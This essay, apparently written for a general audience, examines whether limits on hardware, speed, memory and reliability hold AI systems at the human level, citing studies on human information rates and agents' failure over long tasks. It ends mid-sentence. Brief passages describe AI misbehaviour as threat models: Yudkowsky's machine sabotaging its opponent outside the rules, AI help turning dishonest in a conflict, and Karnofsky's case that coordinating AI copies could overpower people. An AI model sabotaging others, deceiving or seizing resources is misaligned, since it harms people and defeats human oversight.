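# Do physical and cognitive limits stop AI systems from achieving more than humans?

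## What would it mean for a limit to hold AI systems at the human level?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are finite machines. They run on chips that need electric power, they can process only a limited amount of information at once, and they interact with the world through channels that people built, such as a screen, a network connection or a robot arm. Since the early decades of computing, some researchers have nonetheless expected machines to overtake people. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, a reference article on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Sceptics answer that the limits on any real machine would prevent this.

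The word "intelligence" complicates this dispute unnecessarily, because nobody has a single scale for it. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, uses this example in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, to argue that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He may be right, but we can still compare AI systems with humans task by task. The relevant measure is goal achievement, meaning how reliably and how fast a system brings about the outcomes it is working towards, whatever happens inside it.

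### Having limits and stopping at the human level

Kelly also argues that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, so reason is presumably finite too, and he asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" Hardly anyone disputes that reason is finite, but his question is about how high the limit is, which we can't infer from its existence. Anyone who claims the limit is far above the human level needs evidence too. Kelly provides a little of it himself when he calls a pocket calculator "a genius in math" in the same essay.

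A cheap calculator has room for only eight digits. The exact product of two eight-digit numbers can have sixteen, so the calculator shows a rounded figure or an error message, while a patient person with pencil and paper can work out every digit. The limit is real, but the calculator would still beat a person at everyday arithmetic because it answers at once and almost never makes a mistake.

Yudkowsky gives the more dramatic example of a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still far too hot for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone. Knowing that something has a limit doesn't tell us whether the limit is low or high. Astronomers have independent grounds for thinking supernovae are hot, and a claim that some limit on AI systems lies far above the human level needs independent grounds too.

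A more careful sceptical argument starts from prediction. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence pointed out that uncertainty builds up as a forecaster looks further ahead, until extra computing power no longer helps, and he concluded that intelligent decisions have a fundamental limit. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) accepts that prediction has limits but argues that people need not be anywhere near them. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list of objections and replies, includes the same exchange. Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer turned brain researcher, remarked that "there are always limits", and the reply there is that physics leaves room for enough intelligence to transform the solar system. That reply addresses the right question, how high the limit is, but it needs its own defence.

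### Where a limit sits

A limit can come from the reasoner, the machine it runs on, or the task and the world. The source determines what else would have to be true for the limit to stop AI systems at the human level.

Sotala reports an estimate by the psychologist Gary Klein that people seem to manage about three causal factors and six steps when they imagine how a situation will unfold. Klein suspects that the reason is limited working memory. This is a limit on human minds, and it would hold AI systems back only if they inherited it or had an equally tight one of their own.

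Limits in the machine come from matter, energy and money, and the brain is a machine in this sense too. Whether these limits hold AI systems near the human level depends on how close the brain already is to them. *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay, describes two cases. If the brain is a million times less energy-efficient than the practical limits allow, computer hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it. If the brain is already close to those limits, hardware that matches it will have used up most of the room for improvement.

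Limits in the task or the world apply to people and AI systems alike. Any careful player can force a draw at noughts and crosses, and no machine can beat such a player. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson distinguish two ways a task can leave little headroom, meaning little gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible. People may already do the task almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or the task may be so hard that nothing could do it well. Their example of the second is weather forecasting beyond about ten days, where simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages. Limits in the task or the world hold AI systems at the human level only where people have nearly reached those limits. One reader replied that the post merged two subjects, agreeing that a superintelligence would not be omniscient but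 still expecting ample headroom above humans.

The limit on a task depends on how the task is defined. Yudkowsky notes that a machine bent on winning a real game of noughts and crosses might sabotage its opponent. The limit on play within the rules would still hold, but it would not restrict what the machine could do outside them.

### Models, agents and copies

Most of the AI systems in the current debate are built around large language models, which are programs that continue a text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the continuations are good. The model processes text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer text, so each step in an answer depends on the steps before it. The context window is the text that the model can take into account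 at one time. Instructions, documents and the model's own earlier output must all fit within it, and text that drops out cannot affect the next token unless a program puts it back.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software carries it out and pastes the result into the context window, and the model continues from there. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes how an agent handles a reported fault in a program: it searches the code for the relevant functions, writes a script that reproduces the fault, edits the code, runs the script again, and keeps going until the error disappears. According to AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, compound systems like this, which combine models with other software, have become the dominant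 form of AI. A model's weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run many copies at once. Each copy has its own context window, so it doesn't have access to what another copy has read until software passes it on.

Tim Dettmers, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, also gives an unusually clear example of a binding limit, which is the limit that stops further improvement at a given moment, so that relaxing any other changes little. In 2024 he tested a small open model with eight billion weights on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. It solved practically none of them, while the commercial models of the day solved around 30%. Dettmers read through its attempts and found that poor copying, rather than a lack of intelligence, was holding it back. It got function names slightly wrong when it called its tools, so the tools found nothing and the attempt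 went off course. He added a search that matched each garbled name to the nearest real one, and the score rose from 0% to 7%. The model also sometimes left out the closing tag that a tool call requires, and fixing that raised the score to 14%. Further repairs brought it to 24%, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 25%.

A much better reasoner that had the same trouble copying names would presumably also have scored close to zero. Once newer open models could copy accurately, Dettmers found that the obstacle had become a shortage of training data. Failing a test therefore doesn't show whether the obstacle is fundamental or superficial, and a list of a system's limits is a poor guide to its performance unless we know which limit is holding it back.

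### Measured against whom

"The human level" is ambiguous until someone specifies whether the AI system is being compared with one person, an organisation, or humankind with all its tools. Good's definition uses any one man as the comparison. Yudkowsky sets a higher bar, requiring a superintelligence's judgements to be at least as good as those of every human and every human group. He also grades performance within a single domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than all people most of the time), strongly superhuman, or optimal (impossible to improve). A machine that plays noughts and crosses perfectly is optimal but not superhuman, because people can also play it perfectly.

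Whether a calculator exceeds the human level depends on the people and tools it is compared with. It outperforms one person with a pencil, but the same calculator has no advantage over an accounts department where every clerk has one.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build their case on this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They propose discussing power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, instead of intelligence. Modern people are physically similar to their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool, so an AI system should be compared with a group of people who also have AI. Even in chess, where a program easily beats any unaided player, a player with the same program can match it simply by deferring to it.

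People who use different classes easily misunderstand each other. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, objected that there was no evolutionary pressure on the savanna to make humans as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, also named *AI as Normal Technology*, that their claim was about trained teams with good data and software, whose abilities increase as the tools improve, and not about the biological brain.

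If their human side may always consult the AI system, it can hardly fall behind, and the conclusion is nearly true by definition. Their choice of class also assumes that the system's help is available and honest. That assumption would fail in a conflict between people and AI systems, where the fair comparison would be between all the copies of the system together and humankind with whatever tools it could still trust. The AI side also needs to be specified, as a single system or a whole class. The Technium argues that machines as a class beat any individual person at running, lifting and cutting, but that no single machine beats an average person at everything he or she does.

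### Four positions

Four answers are common. Sotala treats the limits on human thinking as largely accidents of biology, as do Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, much more boldly, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On this view, machines can escape those limits because they can hold more in mind, run faster, go without sleep and copy themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think human limitations matter less in most real-world tasks than they do in chess. In many tasks, including forecasting and persuasion, they believe trained people are already close to the irreducible error, which remains however good the reasoner is. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), argues that computation is physical and that each further equal step of progress takes exponentially more resources. He says chips no longer improve enough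 to offset this, and he expected the scaling-up of AI to last only one or perhaps two more years. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who now works at the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems could overpower people without thinking any better than people do, if enough copies with human-like skills worked together and gathered their own resources.

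These positions conflict less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, but they disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much power the extra capability would bring. Even if they are right that no forecaster will ever do much better than a good human team, Karnofsky's argument would still stand, because it depends only on copies being as good as skilled people. Dettmers's argument challenges Karnofsky's more directly, since every copy needs a chip to run on. But if progress stopped, AI systems would be held at the human level only in the tasks where they had not already passed it.

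## Which limits on human thinking come from having a human brain?

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Thomas Griffiths, who works on psychology and computer science at Princeton University, names three limits on human thinking: people have limited time to learn, a single brain to think with, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another. He notes that all animals share these limits, but computers need not have them.

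### Time, computation and communication

A hundred years is about 877,000 hours, so hardly anyone gets close to a million hours of experience. To survive, people often have to learn from far less. Griffiths remarks that people living among tigers would not have survived if they had needed thousands of examples to recognise one. Lifespan also affects how long it is worth experimenting, because a discovery is more useful to someone who has decades left to use it. This may be one reason children explore so much.

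How much experience a machine gets depends mostly on its developer's budget. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the best Go players in history, learned from several human lifetimes of simulated games. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on over 400 billion tokens of text. Griffiths calculated that someone speaking 150 words a minute without a break would need more than 5,000 years to say that much. He seems to have counted every token as a word. At three quarters of a word per token, the answer is closer to 3,800 years, which is still far longer than a human life.

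The second limit is computation. When a problem is too big for one computer, an engineer can add more, but a person has to find a way of thinking that fits into one brain. Griffiths believes this is why people split problems into parts. For example, twenty moves are enough to solve any scrambled Rubik's cube, but researchers needed a great deal of computer time to establish that. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet and work in stages, such as completing one side first.

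Griffiths argues that a machine with enough computation doesn't need to work in stages, because it can plan all the way to the goal. Some moves by AI systems have seemed alien to Go experts because no intermediate goal explained them. But machines rarely have enough computation to plan this way on real problems. Coding agents, for example, still repair code in stages, so machines have only partly escaped this limit.

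Limited communication makes the other two limits harder to get around. If a tiger eats an experienced hunter, most of what he knew is lost. Griffiths points out that a system might lose little in the same accident if it had already passed its data to another copy. People have only indirect substitutes for this, such as teaching, writing and scientific journals. Griffiths sees language itself as a way to get closer to copying information between brains.

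Copies of a model share everything it learned in training, but whatever one copy reads afterwards can reach the others only as text or through more training. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which he imagines a billion copies pooling their memories so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the last hour. Bostrom adds that direct transfer would need a standard format for memories. Language models already have a standard format in written text, but people use it too.

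### Ten bits a second

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) tried to measure how fast people think. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about a billion. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten bits a second is like choosing one of about 1,000 equally likely actions (ten 2s multiplied together) every second.

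To get such a figure, Zheng and Meister ask how many different actions a person could have taken in the time, and ignore variations that make no difference to the task. An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or two a second. Each English character carries only about one bit, because the letters before it usually make it easy to guess. The calculation is then:

2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second

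How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, and neither does yawning. The typist slows down sharply when the text is a random string of characters, which suggests that typing speed depends on the predictability of English.

The fingers might be the bottleneck here, so Zheng and Meister also looked at perception and memory. In one competition, a player studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. A record holder needed about 5.5 seconds of study to take in one of roughly 2^65 possible arrangements. That is 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5. Their full table lists rates as high as 50, for recognising objects, and 28 to 45 for reading. Because the rates differ tenfold, the figure of 10 is only a rough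 centre.

The figure of a billion bits a second comes from the eye, which has six million colour-sensitive cells that can each transmit about 270 bits a second. The comparison is slightly unfair, because it compares everything the cells could transmit with only the distinctions that matter to a task. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits a second, so more than nine tenths of the billion is lost before the signal leaves the eye, though the remaining gap is still a factor of ten million.

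Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he said in Zimmer's (2024) *New York Times* article, although he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Sauerbrei and a colleague later replied in *Nature Neuroscience* with *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites this reply as an example of resistance to the claim. Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, argues that the constant feedback between senses and muscles is part of conscious experience.

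Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices a second about which face to turn, while practised routines, the spinal cord and the sense of touch handle the rest. The 10 bits measure those choices, so the figure is a poor guide to how a robot compares with an athlete but a reasonable one for typing or memorising. Jiang also points out that all the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so people could be thinking faster than they can express, though how much faster is unknown.

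A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, so slow neurons can't be the whole explanation. People also seem unable to follow several lines of thought at once. Even chess grandmasters consider their candidate moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if we could have a thousand parallel thoughts at 10 bits a second each, and that why we can't is "a deep mystery". Zheng and Meister's best guess is that brains evolved to steer an animal, which is in only one place at a time and has one movement to choose. If so, this limit is an accident of biology, and there is no reason to expect a machine to share it.

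This limit may also be hard for people to remove. Elon Musk has described his implant company Neuralink as an answer to the "bandwidth problem" of communicating with computers through fingers. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, his brain would communicate with the computer at only about 10 bits a second, which a telephone could handle. Jiang instead expects implants to bring real gains at first, then much smaller ones as the number of electrodes grows.

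At the estimated rate of 10 bits a second, a person who took in information for a century without sleeping would collect less than four gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's connections could store at most about 50 terabytes, more than 10,000 times as much. On these figures, the speed at which people take in information limits how much they know, so a bigger memory would not help.

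### What a digital mind could change

Working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, has room for only four or five chunks, by Bostrom's estimate. A chunk is anything the mind treats as one unit, so 1066 is four digits to a child and one date to an English historian. A context window can hold an entire book, but Bostrom warns against comparing working memory directly with a computer's memory, and the same warning applies to context windows. A model has access to all the text in its window but may not connect two facts in it. People can also use notebooks to work from more than five chunks, although they can only think about a few at a time.

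*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists many advantages that a mind running on a computer could have over a human one, including a larger working memory. The list covers both AI systems and uploads, which are hypothetical copies of human minds running as software. The paper was written years before the current language models, so we can compare its list with the AI systems that now exist.

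Copying is the advantage that AI systems have most fully realized. In the United States, Sotala reports, raising a child costs more than $200,000 over 18 years, and it may take another decade before the child does productive work. Copying a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it. Digital minds were also expected to copy individual skills, with one mind mastering a skill and passing the relevant module to others. This works less neatly in a language model, because its skills aren't in separate parts that a developer can easily extract. The developer can instead train the skill into one set of weights and distribute the whole set.

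A digital mind could modify itself in several ways. It could improve its own algorithms, which can bring large gains. Sotala cites a production-planning problem on which performance rose by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with faster hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. A digital mind could also design new mental modules, such as one that recognises when two differently written programs are the same program, as directly as we see that a shirt is still blue under a yellow lamp. And it could edit its motives so that it never got bored or tired of its work.

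Sotala acknowledges that most of this depends on minds being easy to understand and modify. He thought an artificial mind might read its own design documents. But no programmer chose a language model's weights, and the model can learn very little about how it works by reading them. Sotala also suggested making many altered copies, testing them, and keeping the ones that do better, which is more realistic because it needs only trial and error.

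He also lists human handicaps. Asked how much a company will have grown in five years, people tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has been growing so far. Sotala treats such shortcuts as faults that a digital mind could avoid. Griffiths is kinder to them. He describes good thinking under limits as choosing the computation with the largest value of

expected benefit of the resulting action − cost of the computation

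A shortcut that is sometimes wrong can score best on this measure if careful thought takes a lot of time and energy. A machine that needs less of both for each step of thought should take more steps before it settles on an answer, and so make fewer of these mistakes. It may still make some, because a model that learned from human writing may have learned human shortcuts too.

Sotala considers the objection that companies, governments and universities are already agents more powerful than any individual, so digital minds would bring more of the same. Sotala replies that organisations can add people to do more work side by side, but cannot make any chain of thought run faster. They also become less efficient as they grow. It matters a lot whether AI is compared with individuals or organisations, because organisations have already overcome much of the limit on memory and some of the limit on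 communication, though not the limit on speed.

### Would a machine think 10,000 times faster?

A small difference in speed adds up. Sotala notes that a mind running 10% faster than another gains more than a month each year. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argue for a far bigger difference. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Suppose that reproducing the effect of one neural spike takes 1,000 switchings, each of which has to wait for the one before. Taking one billion switchings a second, we get:

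1,000,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

At that rate a machine would get through a year of human thought in about 53 minutes.

Yudkowsky and Soares's allowance of 1,000 transistor switchings covers passing on a neuron's spike but not calculating whether to fire, so they don't claim it would be enough to simulate a neuron in full. They say nobody agrees on how long that calculation takes, though they would be surprised if it needed many more than 1,000 steps in series. Their argument is about what physics allows, with existing transistors as the example, and it assumes that someone has found out how to arrange the transistors to do the same work as a brain.

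A reasonable round figure for the writing speed of a large commercial model today is 100 tokens a second. That is 75 words a second, or 4,500 words a minute, which is 30 times as fast as speech at 150 words a minute. On Zheng and Meister's measure, it is about 375 bits a second if the text is as hard to predict as ordinary English.

A chip running at two billion cycles a second, the speed Bostrom gives for a modern processor, goes through 20 million cycles for each of those tokens. The chip spends much of that time waiting. Every token passes through a long series of layers, and each layer needs the result of the one before. The chip also has to fetch the weights from memory, which is much slower than switching a transistor. Suppose the weights take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 5,000 gigabytes a second. The chip can then read all the weights 50 times a second. If every token needs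 all the weights and each reading produces one token, the chip can write at most 50 tokens a second in a single answer. Faster transistors wouldn't raise that limit. The model also can't simply start on the next hundred tokens while it waits, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Engineers can spread the weights over many chips, which read their shares at the same time, but the chips then have to exchange results. Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, gives the general rule. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel on n processors, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

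1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n)

When 90% of the work can run in parallel, a thousand processors make the job only 9.9 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster. Extra processors are still useful for answering more people at once or working on a larger problem, which is very different from making one mind think faster.

The factor of 30 also depends on what we count. The average typist in a large Finnish study, which Zimmer describes, managed 51 words a minute, and our model writes almost 90 times as fast. But many models write out long working before they answer. If a model writes ten tokens of working for every token of the answer, the finished text appears less than three times as fast as speech. The model's advantage is larger in reading, because the words already exist and it can process many of them at once.

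So a 10,000-fold speed advantage may be physically possible, but present language models don't have it, and faster transistors alone wouldn't give it to them. They do produce text tens of times faster than people, a gap no person could close by working harder. Zheng and Meister go further and conclude that machines will excel at every human task because computing power doubles every two years. That doesn't follow, since making a machine faster doesn't enable it to do a task it couldn't do before.

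### Learning from few examples

Griffiths argues that human limits are also the source of human strengths. People have little time to learn, so they must learn from little data, and they can do so only if they already lean towards the right answers. Machine-learning researchers call this inductive bias, which means whatever influences a learner's conclusions besides the data. A newborn gazelle that runs shortly after birth relies on it almost entirely.

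Suppose one of 1,024 equally likely rules is correct and each observation eliminates half of those that remain. A learner who considers every rule needs ten observations to find the correct one. A learner whose bias limits the search to four rules needs only two, but will never find the correct rule if it isn't among those four. Biases that evolved for recognising tigers may therefore not be much use in particle physics.

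Someone who hears three hours of speech a day for twenty years hears about 200 million words. GPT-3's training text had about 1,500 times as many, and developers have trained later models on far more. People also learn from everything they see and touch, which may make their true supply of data much greater, but Zheng and Meister doubt that this adds much. They give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to seeing about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180. Although the kittens saw the stripes for a long time, the change in what they learned was only log2(180/40), or about two bits. This shows that seeing many images can teach very little about one statistic, but not that people learn equally little from everything else they see.

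Griffiths suggests another reply, that evolution did some of the training in advance. On this view, a machine-learning system's training has to do the work of both evolution and childhood. What humans inherit must be compact, because the human genome holds at most about 0.8 gigabytes by Zheng and Meister's count, and only some of that affects the brain.

Machines can acquire useful biases in two stages as well. In metalearning, or learning to learn, an outer process adjusts the starting point of a learner and an inner process lets it practise on a particular task. In one popular method the learner starts with weights θ, takes one small step of training on task t, and ends with weights φ:

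φ = θ − α × (slope of the error on task t at θ)

Here α sets the size of the step. The outer process then looks for the θ that gives the lowest total error across many tasks after that step. This selects for a good starting point for learning, as evolution might.

Training a language model can have a similar effect. *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reported that the trained model could often pick up a task from a few examples in its context window. A model needs enormous amounts of data mainly during its initial training, which the developer has to do only once. The developer can then make as many copies of the model as the hardware allows, whereas a person's twenty years of learning produce only one educated person.

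The human advantage should therefore last longest where more data isn't available. Griffiths mentions particle physics and cosmology, where observations are scarce, and software that has to adapt to new users before they give up on it.

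## Do AI systems tire, or suffer anything like it?

People get worse at a task when they do it for too long or sleep too little. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. Within half an hour, they were detecting 10 to 15% fewer of these jumps. In a 2004 hospital trial, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues found that first-year doctors in intensive care made serious medical errors 36% more often on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more than on one with shorter shifts. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) limited volunteers to six hours in bed a night for two weeks. By the end, the volunteers did about as badly on a test of attention as people who had gone a whole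 night without sleep, and most didn't realise how impaired they were.

A language model isn't depleted by use, because use doesn't change its weights, so a copy that starts at midnight works as well as one that starts at noon. The text in the context window does change during a run, however. Long runs often go wrong, sometimes in ways that look like tiredness, so we need to know the cause.

### Small errors over many steps

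An AI agent can fail more often on a long run than a short one even if its performance never declines. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of getting through n steps is pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, it completes 100 steps only 37% of the time.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
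|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The last column comes from a formula in Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is

ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues point out that compounding error, often cited as a reason for pessimism about AI agents, also magnifies the benefit of small gains in accuracy. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it lets an agent handle tasks ten times as long. Progress could therefore seem to be stalling on benchmarks of short questions while the length of feasible tasks is growing quickly.

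The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and the agent never repairs a mistake, and neither assumption is quite true. A coding agent that runs its program and reads the error message can often fix the fault, which makes long tasks easier than the table suggests. But they are harder if the error rate rises during the run.

### When errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so that only its length could cause trouble. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of this group, the 32-billion-weight version of Alibaba's open model Qwen3, had a less than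 50% chance of having made no mistakes. A model with constant 99% accuracy would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

The accuracy of individual turns was falling, and there were two plausible reasons. The context window was filling up, so the model had more text to search, and that text included the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that had a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

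Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. This effect shrank as models got bigger, and models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100. More errors in the history lowered accuracy further, and using a larger model didn't help. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of the text, and a likely continuation of a list full of mistakes is another mistake. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

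The problem could be fixed, at least on this task. "Thinking" models, which developers train to write out their working before they answer, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their written working didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting old turns also helped ordinary models, but telling them to check themselves didn't completely solve the problem.

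Thinking also greatly extended what a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, even the biggest models managed no more than about six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and OpenAI's GPT-5 2,176. These results are for 2025 models. They may not carry over to tasks where each step depends on the one before, because addition can in principle be split into parts and done in parallel.

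Thinking doesn't make the problem of length disappear altogether. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 and four other commercial models on repetitive tasks such as moving every letter in a string one place along the alphabet. If errors at different positions were independent, the chance of a perfect answer would shrink by a constant factor with each extra letter. It fell faster than that on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then collapsed. One formula that fits the data is

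chance of a perfect answer = exp(−β × N × α^(N−1))

Here N is the length of the task, β is a basic error rate, and α measures how much extra length raises that rate. For example, if β = 0.001 and α = 1.03, the model gets 50 letters right 81% of the time. If errors were independent, it would get 100 letters right 65% of the time, but the formula gives only 15%.

The collapse came at lengths between 7 and 344, far too short to fill a modern context window. Hou and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism, and several other formulas fit the data about as well or better. They also switched off all tools. An agent that is allowed to write code can avoid the collapse, because a few lines of code can shift letters without error.

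A more recent paper, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), tested what fails first in a long run. Models worked through a stream of records while recognising codes they had already seen, applying rules to the current record, and keeping a counter. They never lost count in the basic version, and their results on the rules stayed steady, but they made more mistakes about repeated codes as the run went on. The increase came from codes that had last appeared many records earlier and from new codes that the models wrongly recognised. When codes reappeared after the same number of records, the models did no worse late in the run than early in it, whereas a tired person presumably would have. The task had become harder because there was more to remember.

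The counter was reliable while the context was clean, but it failed in every repetition of the experiment when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each step. These were open models with 4 to 32 billion weights, and the larger ones made fewer mistakes about repeated codes, so a leading commercial model might do better.

### Losing the thread of a conversation

Most people use language models in conversation, where they rarely give all the relevant facts at once. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. One was a school problem about a boy called Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay will take to get ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages, with at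 most one new piece of information in each. The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 of these simulated conversations, with a second language model playing the user.

When the instruction was split across several messages, the models performed on average 39% worse than when they received it all at once. Splitting it lost little information, since putting all the pieces into one message restored 95% of the original performance. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. The models' good runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models tended to guess at missing facts, propose a full solution too early, and then keep to it when later messages contradicted it.

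Unlike fatigue, this can happen after only two messages. Thinking didn't prevent it, although it had prevented self-conditioning. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 got just as lost as the other models. This is probably because each turn of the adding task supplied everything the model needed for the next step, whereas the snowball problem left facts out, and a model that writes longer answers has more room to make assumptions about them.

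*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models haven't lost any ability, but misunderstand what users mean. It reports that a method for reducing these misunderstandings recovers much of the loss. The 95% result supports this explanation, since the models could evidently solve the problems. The explanation doesn't help a user who fails to notice that the conversation has gone wrong, but it means the limit is in how the model handles an incomplete request.

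### Does an agent have a half-life?

Testing how task length affects agents in practice requires tasks that resemble real work. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has assembled a collection of mostly software tasks and measured how long skilled people take to do them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. Its 80% horizon is the length it completes in four out of five. The agent's own speed doesn't affect the measure, so a task that takes people four hours counts as four hours even if the agent finishes it in ten minutes.

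The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple rule fitted METR's early results. An agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has got, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

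2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work would have a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under the formula, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon only about a seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data.

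A later model fitted much less well. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. Ord's rule predicts

0.32 × 289 minutes ≈ 93 minutes

for the 80% horizon, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The model was doing surprisingly well on long tasks, or surprisingly badly on short ones.

Some of this may be measurement error. The low end of METR's margin of error for the 50% horizon was 1 hour 49 minutes, although even that would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that a term in the fitting procedure had made the success curves too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered all models' 80% horizons. Correcting this would narrow the gap, though METR describes the distortion as slight.

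Ord came to doubt that the failure rate was constant. A reanalysis by Gus Hamilton had used a more flexible curve with an extra number, k, which is below 1 if the failure rate falls during a task, 1 if it is constant, and above 1 if it rises. Every model's k was below 1, mostly around 0.6. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him because its k was similar to that of other models. With k = 0.6, its 80% horizon should have been about 44 minutes, which is closer to the actual 27 but still too high.

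There is another explanation, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his first paper. Two tasks that take a person equally long may not be equally hard for an agent. Suppose 60% of METR's tasks suit the agent well, with a half-life of 18 hours, and the other 40% suit it badly, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The failure rate is constant within every task. The overall success rate is then

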